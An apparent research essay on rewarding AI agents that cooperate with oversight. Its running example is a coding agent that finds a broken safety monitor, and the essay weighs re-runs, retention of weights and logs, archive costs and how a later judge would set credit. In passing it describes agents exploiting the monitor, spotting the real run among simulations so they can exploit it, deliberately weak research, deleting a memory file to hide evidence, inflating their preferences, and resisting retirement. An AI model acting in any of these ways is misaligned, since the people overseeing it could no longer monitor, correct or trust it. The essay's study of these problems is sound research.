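Suppose they announced 99 re-runs that the agent could not tell from the original. An agent that considered all 100 occasions equally likely would think it had a 1% chance of being in the original run. It could expect to gain almost nothing by exploiting the broken monitor, because in 99 cases out of 100 the monitor would be part of a simulation. It might therefore report the fault whatever its goals were. The announcement would have worked, but the judge would learn little from the report about how the agent behaves when it is sure the situation is real.

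An announcement would also make the re-runs more faithful in one way. The agent would have suspected in 2026 that it was in a simulation, so the same suspicion in a re-run would match the original situation.

The judge would then have to decide what to delete. Removing only the reward shows how the agent acts when it still expects a re-run but no payment. Removing the announcement as well shows how it acts when it expects neither. These tests measure different things, so the agent might report the fault in 65% of runs in one and 40% in the other.

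An announcement also gives the agent a reason to look for differences between the original run and the re-runs. If it could recognize the original, for example because a website answered in a way that no simulator would imitate, it could exploit the fault there and report it in every re-run. The judge would then see perfect behavior in 99 re-runs and could discover the exploit only from the 2026 log.

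## What do developers keep, and what would an adequate archive hold?

Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of its released models for as long as the company exists, but it normally deletes business customers' inputs and outputs within 30 days. If the coding agent ran on an Anthropic model, the judge would probably have the model's weights, but would probably have a log only if the company that used the agent had kept one.

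### Promises to keep weights

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) covers all publicly released models and, from then on, all models the company deploys for significant internal use. Anthropic can't keep every old model in service, because the cost grows roughly in proportion to the number of models. It calls storing the weights a "small and low-cost first step".

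Anthropic repeats the promise in a document about the character it wants Claude to have, but makes an exception for "extreme cases", such as a legal requirement to delete the weights. It also says it will try to preserve them even if it ceases to exist as a company. This matters because a judge may need the weights decades after 2026.

The promise doesn't cover models that Anthropic tests but abandons before release without using them much internally. Such a model might have admitted to being misaligned, a kind of cooperation Davidson wants to reward. The 2025 commitments also don't mention system prompts, serving software or users' conversations. *Model weight preservation*, an essay on the promise, takes "weights" to include the model's architecture and the code that runs it. This is a natural reading, since nobody can run the weights without both, but Anthropic has not said so explicitly.

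When Anthropic retires a model, it also interviews the model about its development and use and keeps the transcript. The judge could learn from the transcript what the model said it wanted. It would be weaker evidence of what the model would have done, since models' answers, including those of Mythos 5, don't always match their behavior.

Anthropic has gone further with Claude Opus 3, which it retired on January 5, 2026, but still offers to paying users of its chat product and to developers who ask for access, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. It has not promised to do the same for every model. Keeping a model in service lets researchers measure its behavior while the original chips still work and the engineers who built the system can still answer questions.

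OpenAI's nearest equivalent is a post by its chief executive, Sam Altman. LatestLY reports that when GPT-4 left ChatGPT, he wrote that OpenAI would keep the model's weights on "a special hard drive" for future historians. His post covers only GPT-4 and sets no terms. In *Developer api/concern gpt-4*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer asks the company to publish a clear policy on what happens to the weights of retired models.

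Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that Anthropic's steps went beyond anything he had seen at other labs. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta do not appear to have published a comparable commitment.

Openly released weights don't depend on such a promise, because anyone can download and keep a copy. TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) notes that a model on your own server is never retired. But whoever ran the model in 2026 chose the prompt and the tools, and may have changed the weights. If thousands of companies ran it, the records of those choices would be scattered among them. The release may also reveal little about the developer's other models. When OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b, Fortune (2025) reported that the company was still keeping the architecture, routing and training data of its most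 advanced models secret.

### Objections to keeping every model

Some models may be too dangerous to keep. In *On model weight preservation* (2025), Olle Häggström imagines that Anthropic releases a model and later discovers that it is extremely good at designing biological weapons, hacking or improving itself. If Anthropic kept the weights after shutting the model down, someone might steal them, or an AI might smuggle them out. Häggström concludes that Anthropic should then break its promise to keep the weights. Because he finds this situation plausible, he thinks Anthropic shouldn't have made the promise.

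A reader of Häggström's essay suggested keeping such weights offline in a high-security facility, perhaps with a date for permanent deletion. Häggström accepts that offline storage may sometimes make sense, but worries that an earlier promise would distort the decision. Anthropic allows itself an exception for extreme cases, though the only example it gives is a legal duty to delete. *Model weight preservation* treats Häggström's concern as fairly compelling and argues that a promise with safety exceptions is more credible than an absolute one.

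Safety exceptions complicate the compensation proposal. The AIs whose cooperation matters most are the ones that could help a takeover succeed, and those are also the AIs whose weights a cautious developer is most likely to delete. An AI that knew this would have less reason to count on a later review. A developer could reduce the problem by promising to keep the logs and to run whatever tests it could before deleting the weights.

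Häggström also rejects one of Anthropic's reasons for the promise, which is that models facing replacement have misbehaved in tests. He argues that if people have to choose a policy because the alternative might provoke an AI, they should not have built that AI. This is a reason not to build such an AI, but it is less help to a developer that already has one.

Storing the weights may also do nothing for the AI itself. *Model weight preservation* compares weights to DNA. If scientists used your DNA after your death to create happy people with your genes, you wouldn't expect to wake up as one of them, and their happiness wouldn't make up for your suffering. Perhaps what matters morally is a single conversation, or a model running on particular hardware, and a stored copy of the weights might preserve neither. An AI that reasoned this way might not care about the promise to keep its weights.

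The essay acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, because weights encode a model's psychology, while DNA doesn't encode a person's. It also considers the view that an AI survives through any copy that inherits its psychology, but concludes that a single stored copy might still leave most running copies without a successor. Keeping all the hardware would be far too expensive. Three language models estimated that storing one copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 would cost under $100 a year, and that keeping all the hardware that runs it would cost a million to a hundred million times more.

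These doubts affect who could receive a reward more than they affect the evidence. The judge needs a copy that behaves as the coding agent did, even if it isn't the same individual.

The judge can't get that copy from the weights alone. *Model Weight Preservation is not enough* calls on developers to save conversations too, each with a pointer to the model that took part. Its reason is welfare, since each conversation might involve a separate conscious being. *Model weight preservation* says saved chats matter little for survival, because most of a model's psychology is in its weights. But the judge wants to know what an agent would have done on one occasion, and that can depend on a single sentence of its context.

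Even a perfect archive would not satisfy critics who object to retirement itself. Starlight (2026), in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, reports evidence that many models, especially older Claude models, are strongly averse to retirement, and argues that retiring them damages alignment.

### How long records of use last

The companies keep usage records for much less time than they keep weights. The table is based on Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, its consumer page, *How long do you store my data?*, and OpenAI's documentation. The rule for OpenAI's monitoring logs comes from Arkolith's *OpenAI Keeps Zero Data Retention for Frontier Models*.

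| Record | Usual rule |
|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs in Anthropic's API | Anthropic deletes them within 30 days, with exceptions |
| A Claude chat that a consumer deletes | Anthropic removes it from its storage within 30 days |
| Claude chats that a consumer lets Anthropic train on | Anthropic keeps them for up to 5 years (October 2025 version) |
| Content in OpenAI's API monitoring logs | OpenAI may keep it for up to 30 days |
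| Enterprise data that a customer asks OpenAI to delete | OpenAI keeps it for no more than 30 days |

Even the five-year limit would run out long before a judge looked at the case in the 2050s.

Some customers have zero-data-retention contracts, under which the provider doesn't keep their prompts and responses in the usual way. OpenAI requires customers to get approval first. Anthropic has moved toward keeping more data by requiring customers with these contracts to turn on retention before using models it designates.

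Anthropic can keep API data longer if it needs the data to enforce its usage policy. Sessions in which a customer may have broken the policy are therefore more likely to survive than ordinary ones. A judge who used the surviving logs to estimate how often agents behaved badly could get too high a figure.

People often have a legal right to have their data deleted. Article 17 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, requires companies to erase personal data "without undue delay" when the right applies, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms. European regulators usually interpret this as within a month. Article 17 has an exception for archiving in the public interest and for scientific or historical research, but it is unclear whether this would cover logs that a company keeps to reward an AI.

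The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to record events automatically, and companies have to keep the logs for at least six months. But a list of events is not the model's full context, and an ordinary coding agent would probably not count as high-risk.

### Keeping logs without exposing users

To rebuild the coding agent's situation, the judge needs material that users most want to protect, such as private files, employees' messages and notes about the user. Nobody in 2026 knows which session a judge will ask about, so a provider that wanted to be ready would have to keep every session. Users would bear the risk of a leak and get little in return.

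The conflict is mildest when a developer uses its own agents to maintain its own software, because the developer already owns most of the files. These agents may also have the best opportunities to interfere with oversight. A business customer can keep its own logs after the provider deletes its copy. A reader of *Model Weight Preservation is not enough* suggested letting consumers choose to have their conversations saved.

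A company could also encrypt its logs and split the key among, say, five trustees, so that any three together could open a log. If each user's records had their own key, the company could honor a deletion request by having the trustees destroy their parts of that key. The arrangement has to last for decades, though. Trustees may lose their parts, and a thief who copies the encrypted logs can wait for a way to break the encryption.

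In a more speculative version, the company destroys the key at the start, so nobody can read the logs until computers are powerful enough to break the encryption. The company could set the difficulty by destroying only part of the key, since each missing bit doubles the number of keys to try. But it would have to guess how fast computers will improve, and a thief with enough computing power could open the logs as easily as the judge.

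Arkolith describes a related approach at OpenAI, whose safety checks can look for patterns across a customer's interactions while the content stays on the customer's computers or is encrypted with keys the customer controls. A company could store logs for later judges in the same way, but the logs would be lost if the customer closed down or threw away the key.

### What a hash can do

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. The common SHA-256 method produces a 32-byte hash for a file of any length. Changing one letter of the file gives a completely different hash, and recovering a long, unpredictable text from its hash is not practical.

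If the provider had lodged a hash of the coding agent's log with an outside body in 2026, it could then have deleted the log. If the customer had kept a copy, the judge could compute the copy's hash and compare it with the lodged one. A match would show that nobody had altered the copy since 2026.

If three versions of the system prompt are known, the judge can also hash all three and see which one matches the recorded hash. This works only for exact text, because a single extra space changes the hash. The company should therefore hash the system prompt, the tool list and each message separately, so that one missing file doesn't prevent the judge from checking the rest.

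If every copy of the log is gone, nobody can recover it from the hash. The hash also doesn't prove that the log was complete, because the company could have removed a message before computing the hash.

Hashes can leak private information too. Anyone who knows that a hashed message contains only a ten-digit phone number can hash all ten billion possibilities and find the phone number. The company can prevent this by adding a secret random number to the message before hashing it, but the judge will then need the random number as well.

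### Four levels of archive

Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024) quotes a proposal by Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman for preserving advanced AIs. Ideally, a developer would save the full state of every running copy when it stops. If that costs too much, they suggest keeping enough to reconstruct the state exactly, including random seeds and users' keystrokes, or, failing that, as much as possible. *Project Ideas* also lists open questions, such as when a developer needs to store prompts as well as weights.

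For the judge, what an adequate archive must hold depends on the question. The table shows what each level of archive allows for the four questions about the coding agent's past behavior. Each level includes everything in the rows above it.

| Archive | What it wrote that day | How likely it was to report, with and without the promise | Whether this run would have had the same tokens without the promise | Whether this run would still have reported |
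|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights only | No | Only in situations the judge invents | No | No |
| Plus the inference stack | No | Only in invented situations, but with the original sampling and arithmetic | No | No |
| Plus full contexts, outputs and random seeds | Yes | For its next message from any recorded point | For its next message | For its next message |
| Plus snapshots of tools and environment | Yes | For the whole task | For the whole task, if the archive also covers outside chance events | For the whole task, on the same condition |

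The software has to save the agent's last message separately, because no later context includes it.

If the archive holds the contexts and seeds but no snapshot of the environment, the judge can remove the promise from the context, restart the agent just before it reported the fault, and see what it writes next. To measure the promise's full effect, the judge has to restart the agent earlier, and then needs the snapshot because the agent might open different files.

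The inference stack has to include the chat template, the sampler's code and settings, the numerical routines, and either working chips or an accurate emulator. If the software wasn't batch-invariant, the archive also needs the batch records. Even with a complete archive, the judge would have to choose a convention for what counts as "the same luck" and simulate any people the agent contacts.

### A worked example of a log

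A researcher has already built much of the logging that the judge would need. Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, describes TRACE, an open-source program for experiments on AI agents. For each run, it records:

- the system prompt
- the complete context before each call to the model
- the request as the software sent it to the model's provider
- every tool description and every tool call
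- how the software selected each memory, turned it into text, inserted it and changed it
- every change to the files in the agent's workspace
- the model that the researcher requested and the model that the provider reported using

The two model names can differ. TecAdmin reports that Google planned to send requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to a newer model from December 1, 2026. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, it moved users' GPT-4o conversations to newer models, so one chat may contain replies from different models.

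Hagar's experiment shows why the memory records matter. He asked six models a total of 3,000 questions about the 2026 US midterm elections, changing the memory without changing the search results. A one-sentence memory that the user liked a certain publisher made that publisher 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to appear among the first three sources. A memory about the user's houseplant had no detectable effect. A judge given the question, search results and answer, but not the memory, could easily have blamed the model for favoring the publisher.

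TRACE would not be enough for the judge. When TRACE calls a commercial model through its provider, it can't record the weights, the serving software or the sampler's random numbers. It also starts each run in a fresh temporary workspace, whereas the coding agent worked on existing software. The judge would therefore also need a copy of the files as they were when the agent started. Hagar doesn't try to reproduce commercial products such as Claude Code, and their makers would have to add this kind of logging themselves. They would also have to save any hidden reasoning and messages that a filter blocked.

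### What full logs would cost

Disk space for text is cheap. If a provider's models read and write a trillion new tokens a day, at four bytes each, the logs take up 4 terabytes a day before compression, or about 1,460 terabytes a year. At an assumed $50 per terabyte, the disks for one copy of a year's logs would cost about $73,000. Bostrom and Shulman suggest spending perhaps 0.1% of the cost of running an AI on storing it, which would be $10 million a year for a company that spends $10 billion a year on running its models.

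Logs would take up far more space if the software saved the whole context at every call. An agent that makes 100 calls, with 1,000 new tokens each time, ends with a context of 100,000 tokens, but the saved copies would total about 5 million tokens, or 50 times as many. The software can avoid this by saving only the new text at each call and a note of anything it deleted or summarized.

The sampler's random numbers are better archived as a seed than in full. A Gumbel-max sampler with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens draws 100,000 random numbers for each token it writes, which take up 400 kilobytes at four bytes each. If a tenth of the trillion tokens were output, these numbers would fill 40,000 terabytes a day. A seed takes a few bytes per request and reproduces the same numbers, provided the archive also holds the generator's code and the order in which the software used the numbers.

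Snapshots of the environment would probably be the largest item. A million sessions a day, each with a 10-gigabyte disk, would need 10,000 terabytes a day. But most of those files would be identical across sessions. If the company stored the shared files once and each session added 100 megabytes, the total would fall to about 100 terabytes a day.

To save money or protect privacy, a company might keep full records only of sessions in which an agent reported a problem with its monitoring. The archive would then omit sessions in which an agent found the same problem but didn't report it. A judge could not use it to work out how often agents failed to report problems, so the company should also keep a random sample of all its sessions.

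## How much weight can a re-run carry in crediting past cooperation?

Even with a complete archive, the judge has to choose what to compare the coding agent's conduct with before working out how much to pay it. The agent made the company safer by reporting the broken monitor, but how much safer depends on what would otherwise have happened. The judge needs a re-run for only some of the possible comparisons.

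### Choosing a baseline

Suppose the risk of a disaster is 3% if nobody reports the fault, 1% if someone does, and 20% if the agent exploits it. Without the promise, the agent would report the fault 40% of the time and otherwise ignore it. An older model that the company could have used instead would report it 50% of the time. The agent did report the fault, so the risk was 1%, and the agent's credit is the baseline risk minus 1%.

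| Baseline | Risk | Credit for the report | What the judge needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent does its job, which includes reporting faults | 1% | None | The agent's instructions |
| The older model does the work | 2% | 1 point | Runs of the older model |
| The agent works without the promise | 2.2% | 1.2 points | Runs of the agent |
| Nobody reports the fault | 3% | 2 points | The log |
| The agent exploits the fault | 20% | 19 points | The log |

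The judge also needs an estimate of the risks themselves, which no re-run of the agent can supply.

In *Let’s compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover*, Davidson suggests the baseline in the third row. He adds that an AI couldn't profit by creating a danger and then removing it, because the calculation would count both actions.

The figure of 1.2 points is based on the assumption that the report is no evidence of how that run would otherwise have gone. The chance that the run would have ended in a report anyway is between 1/7 and 4/7, depending on how the sampler used its random numbers, so the credit is between about 0.9 and 1.7 points.

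No experiment can show which row is right, and each has drawbacks. Under the last row, an agent earns a huge reward for not attacking the company, which is close to paying a ransom. Under Davidson's, an agent earns less the better it would have behaved without the promise, so one that reports the fault only for payment gets the full 2 points and one that would have reported it anyway gets nothing.

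### Ways of paying

Proponents of deals with AIs have considered several ways to set the payment. Paying for labor is simple, because the log records how much work the agent did. But a year of routine coding would then earn more than a single report that a monitor had failed, though the report may matter far more.

With negotiated pay, the two sides agree on terms in advance, and the judge only checks whether the agent met them. This doesn't work for an agent that never had a chance to negotiate, or for one that would reveal its misalignment by opening negotiations. Paying for results covers such agents, but the judge then has to choose a baseline.

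Under a "no regret" rule, an AI gets enough to be better off for having helped, with some margin. Davidson similarly favors compensation that makes cooperation comfortably worthwhile for the AI, as long as the deal is also good for humans. The judge would have to know what the agent wanted and what it gave up. Re-runs could help, because the judge could vary the offer and see how much it takes to change the agent's behavior.

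The no-regret rule favors AIs with worse preferences. An AI that would destroy humanity to make paperclips gives up a lot by cooperating. An AI that wants to make staples but has scruples about hurting people gives up less, so it receives less for the same help. An AI might even make its own preferences more aggressive to receive more, although later investigators could probably detect this and refuse to compensate it.

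### When the promise is also in the weights

To measure how the agent would behave without the promise, the judge deletes the promise from the agent's context. This isn't enough if the agent also learned about the promise in training. Davidson wants developers to write about their commitments on the internet so that AIs will know of them. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* would have a company train its models on the policy and on internal records of how the company follows it. The company would also train models to recognize special tags reserved for statements it guarantees to be true.

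These measures make a promise more believable but harder to remove from a re-run. Suppose the agent reports the fault in 70% of runs with the promise in its context and 40% without it, but would do so in only 25% if it had never heard of such promises. The full effect of such promises is then 45 percentage points, but the judge measures only 30. To find the 25%, the judge would have to train a new model without the relevant documents, and that model would have different weights.

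In each re-run with the promise, the judge makes an offer to a copy of the agent, which raises another problem. Under Forethought's draft, the company would not put false statements between the tags, apart from narrow exceptions for training data and safety tests. If the judge ran 1,000 copies with a tagged promise of payment and 700 reported the fault, the judge would have to pay all 700 or break the policy. Davidson accepts a similar cost in his simulation proposal, which would compensate every simulated AI that cooperates.

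### What people can check at once

The judge has less need for a re-run when the agent's help is easy to check. For example, if an AI hands over an innocent-looking prompt that makes other copies of itself misbehave, engineers can test the prompt the same day.

| What people want from the AI | When they can check it | Which copies have to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that it is misaligned | Usually at once | One may be enough |
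| A report of a broken monitor | At once | The copy that finds the fault |
| Research that is hard to grade | Perhaps months or years later | Possibly many |
| Not attempting a takeover | Only much later, if at all | Nearly all copies that get the opportunity |

The last column matters because an AI may act as if it has different goals under different prompts. That doesn't rule out every deal. Alexa Pan, who studies deals with AIs at Redwood Research, told Transformer that an AI only has to act as if it can make deals. If one copy proves in one conversation that the model is misaligned, the proof is useful even if other copies deny it.

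Inconsistency is a serious problem for the last row. A thousand re-runs of the broken-monitor case show how the agent behaves in that situation, but they don't show whether a copy with another prompt would have helped a takeover. The judge should credit the agent only for the situations the re-runs cover. It is also unclear who should get the credit. Forethought lists the weights, a particular instance with its prompt, and a larger system of many instances as candidates for the "individual" that a company deals with.

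Later checks could add the most in research. Redwood Research imagines a company in March 2028 where a few people coordinate large fleets of AI agents, and the safety team has no idea whether the AIs are scheming. If one of these AIs deliberately did poor research, people might not notice at the time. A later judge could re-run it with a better offer and see whether the work improved. A large improvement would suggest the AI had been holding back, though the judge would need some way to grade the work.

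### How uncertain the effect of the promise is

Suppose the agent reports the fault in 70% of re-runs with the promise and 40% without it. The judge has done enough re-runs to make sampling error negligible. But some of the context is lost, and the judge thinks this could have moved each rate by up to 20 percentage points in either direction.

The true rates could then be anywhere from 50% to 90% with the promise and from 20% to 60% without it. The effect of the promise is therefore between −10 points (50 − 60) and 70 points (90 − 20). The judge doesn't know whether the promise made a report more likely, and it could have made one less likely, perhaps because the agent took the offer for a trick.

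This range assumes that the two errors can point in opposite directions, but many errors will shift both rates the same way. If the judge's copy of the system prompt lacks a line about reporting problems, that line is missing from both sets of runs, and both rates may be too low by a similar amount. An error that moves both rates equally cancels out when the judge subtracts one rate from the other. The table shows how the range narrows as more of the 20-point error becomes shared.

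| Shared part of the error | Separate part, for each rate | Effect of the promise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 20 points | −10 to 70 points |
| 5 points | 15 points | 0 to 60 points |
| 10 points | 10 points | 10 to 50 points |
| 15 points | 5 points | 20 to 40 points |
| 20 points | 0 points | 30 points |

The judge can find out how much of the error is shared by comparing both rates across plausible versions of the lost context, as with the three system prompts earlier. If both rates vary widely between versions but the difference stays near 30 points, most of the error is shared. This works only if the versions include something close to the original.

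A shared cause doesn't always move both rates equally, because no rate can go above 100%. If a missing line had raised the logit of "report" relative to "ignore" by 1, with and without the promise, the rates would have been 86% with the promise and 64% without it, an effect of 22 points. If the line had raised it by 3, the rates would have been 98% and 93%, an effect of only 5 points. The promise still helps in both cases, but by much less than the judge measured.

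Some lost context changes how the agent responds to the promise itself. For example, a stored note that the company had broken an earlier promise might make the agent ignore the new one, but have no effect in runs without the new promise. Losing the note would then cause an error only in the runs with the promise.

The judge can avoid part of this difficulty, because crediting a recorded report against Davidson's baseline requires only the rate without the promise. If that rate is between 20% and 60%, the credit is between 1.6 and 0.8 points of risk. This range is wide but entirely positive, so the judge can be sure that the agent earned some credit without knowing whether the promise helped.

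### Two kinds of mistake

The judge can deny credit to an agent that earned it or pay one that didn't. An AI deciding whether to trust the promise has to consider both. As before, let q be the chance that a cooperator gets paid and r the chance that a defector does. With the values used earlier (10 for the compensation, 100 for a takeover, a 50% chance that humans stay in control and a 1% chance that defection tips the outcome), the AI has reason to cooperate if

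5 × (q − r) > 1 − 0.1 × q.

| Judge's policy | q | r | Left side | Right side | Reason to cooperate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays only when nearly certain | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.985 | No |
| Accepts some doubt | 0.70 | 0.20 | 2.50 | 0.93 | Yes |
| Pays almost everyone | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.905 | No |

A judge who demands near-certainty will rarely pay an AI for cooperating. This can undermine the promise as badly as paying almost everyone, in which case the AI would probably get the money without cooperating.

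A larger reward can sometimes make up for a strict judge. If the AI valued the compensation at 20 instead of 10, it would have enough reason to cooperate even under the strict policy. But an AI with diminishing returns might value twice the payment at only 12, which wouldn't be enough. The risk-averse AIs that Forethought hopes to train would be particularly hard to persuade with a large but unlikely reward.

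A defector that gets the reward may also use it to pursue goals that harm people, so the judge should be more careful with rewards that give an AI power than with a donation to a harmless cause.

### Who chooses the context?

If the company that made the promise also does the re-runs, it can save money by choosing a convenient context. For example, it could use a version of the system prompt that orders the agent to report every fault. The agent would then report nearly every time with or without the promise, and the company could say that it owed nothing. Someone who wanted the agent to win could choose a context in which the agent never reports without the promise.

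This can happen without anyone forging results, even if every experiment is sound. Suppose the effect of the promise varies evenly between 10 and 50 points across all plausible contexts, with an average of 30. If a company tries nine contexts and reports only the lowest result, that result will average about 14 points.

In Forethought's draft, a compliance officer publishes a quarterly report on whether the company has followed the honesty policy, and the company promises not to retaliate against whistleblowers. But the officer is part of the company's own system, and the policy promises compensation only if it doesn't significantly harm the company's other interests. A company could therefore accept the evidence and still decide that paying would cost too much.

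An independent body should choose the contexts and the baseline before anyone sees a result, then publish every run. The company and someone acting for the agent could each propose contexts, citing the surviving records as support. If they couldn't agree, the body could average the results across their proposals, giving more weight to contexts that better predict the recorded text.

### Alternatives to judging by re-runs

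The judge could reward only recorded acts. The log shows that the agent reported the fault, and other records show that the fault was real, so the agent gets a fixed reward. This method takes little work, is hard to manipulate by choosing the context, and is easy for an AI to understand in advance. But it also rewards agents that would have reported anyway, and it misses AIs that cooperated by not doing something. If every reported fault earns a fixed reward, an agent might also break a monitor in order to report it, so someone has to check how the fault arose.

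People could also reward an AI at the time it cooperates. Davidson proposes an "amnesty" under which an AI that admits to being misaligned gets something it wants almost immediately, such as a donation to a cause it cares about or computing time in a secure environment. He suggests the reward could be worth tens of thousands of dollars or more, depending on how much people would pay to know whether an AI is misaligned. An AI with short-term goals may care about an immediate reward but not about one decades away. An immediate reward also doesn't require the AI to trust a future judge.

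A developer can't get the same result by training the AI to confess, because training would push it to say it was misaligned whether or not it was. Paying for confessions creates a weaker version of the same problem, since an aligned AI that wanted the donation could lie. So the developer should pay for evidence that others can check rather than for the confession itself.

Another option is to give AIs what they want without conditions, if doing so takes few resources. Nobody then has to judge their past behavior. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* compares an AI with such wants to a dog that works for food. A hungry dog is less inclined to obey when the trainer can't see what it is doing or when there is food lying around. Likewise, an AI that wants high reward may do poor safety research if nobody can check the work, so it may be better to satisfy it first and let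 it concentrate on the research. But this gives the AI no further reason to cooperate, and it can't work for an AI whose wants are dangerous or take too many resources to satisfy.

Crediting agents by estimated propensity relies most heavily on re-runs. If the judge bases payment only on how copies behave in re-runs, the agent's choice in the original run doesn't affect its payment. An AI that considers only the direct consequences of its choice would have no reason to report. It might still report if it reasoned that its copies would choose as it did, but the promise of payment would work only if the AI reasoned this way. The judge should therefore pay only agents that actually reported and use propensities to set the amount.

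Even then, the total can be too high. Compared with the 2.2% baseline, an agent that reports lowers the risk by 1.2 points, while one that ignores the fault raises it by 0.8. With the promise, 70% of agents report, so the average reduction is 0.6 points. If the judge pays the reporters for their 1.2 points and charges the others nothing, it pays for an average of 0.84 points per agent, 40% more than the promise achieved. The judge could scale down every payment to match. Fining the agents that said nothing would also correct the total, but it would turn an offer into a threat, which proponents of cooperation with AIs want to avoid.

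Better tools for reading weights might reveal whether an agent tends to report faults for payment, from habit or because it supports human oversight. That would help the judge credit cooperation that the log doesn't show, such as research done in good faith. It would also let the judge pay an agent that would have reported a fault without payment, if people decided that good motives deserved a reward. But a motive in the weights may operate only in some contexts, so the judge would still need a record of what the agent had read.

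For the broken monitor, it seems best to pay for the recorded report and use re-runs at most to adjust the amount, because the report is easier to confirm than the effect of the promise. For research that nobody could grade at the time, re-runs and inspection would have to count for more, because the log shows so little.

### What later technology could settle

Optimists can reply that many of these difficulties could disappear by the time of the review, when Davidson expects investigators to have much better tools. They could emulate old chips, run the agent billions of times, read its motives from the weights and simulate its colleagues convincingly. They might also find records that seem lost today, such as a copy of the agent's memory file in a forgotten backup, or work out its contents from other documents.

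Better tools can't recover information that has left no trace. Suppose two possible memory files fit every surviving record equally well. Without the promise, the agent would have reported the fault in 20% of runs with one file and 60% with the other. Better tools could establish both figures exactly, but not which file the agent had read, so the credit could still be either 1.6 or 0.8 points. Nor could they recover random numbers that nobody saved or hidden reasoning that the software deleted. Forethought's draft would require the company to save the weights of every deployed model, but to keep prompts and context only for safety tests and other situations in which the company deceives a model. A company could therefore follow the policy and still lose the record of an ordinary session like the coding agent's.

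A very rich society could pay every agent with a plausible claim. This would be fair to the cooperators, and it might cost almost nothing. But if AIs in 2026 expected this, they would have less reason to cooperate, because they could defect and still expect payment if their claims were plausible.

### Deciding under doubt

The judge can give credit in proportion to the probability instead of all or nothing. If the two memory files are equally likely, the average credit is 1.2 points. The same approach helps with uncertainty about the sampler. In the earlier example, the chance that the promise caused the report was 43% or 60%, depending on the sampler. The judge would give that share of the reward instead of none or all of it, so a mistake about the sampler would change the reward much less.

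The judge also has to consider why a record is missing. If the company chose to delete the memory file, the judge should assume the version that favors the agent and credit 1.6 points. Otherwise, companies could save money by destroying evidence. If the agent deleted the file to hide what it had read, the judge should credit 0.8. If a privacy law required the deletion, neither side is to blame, and the average of 1.2 is a reasonable compromise.
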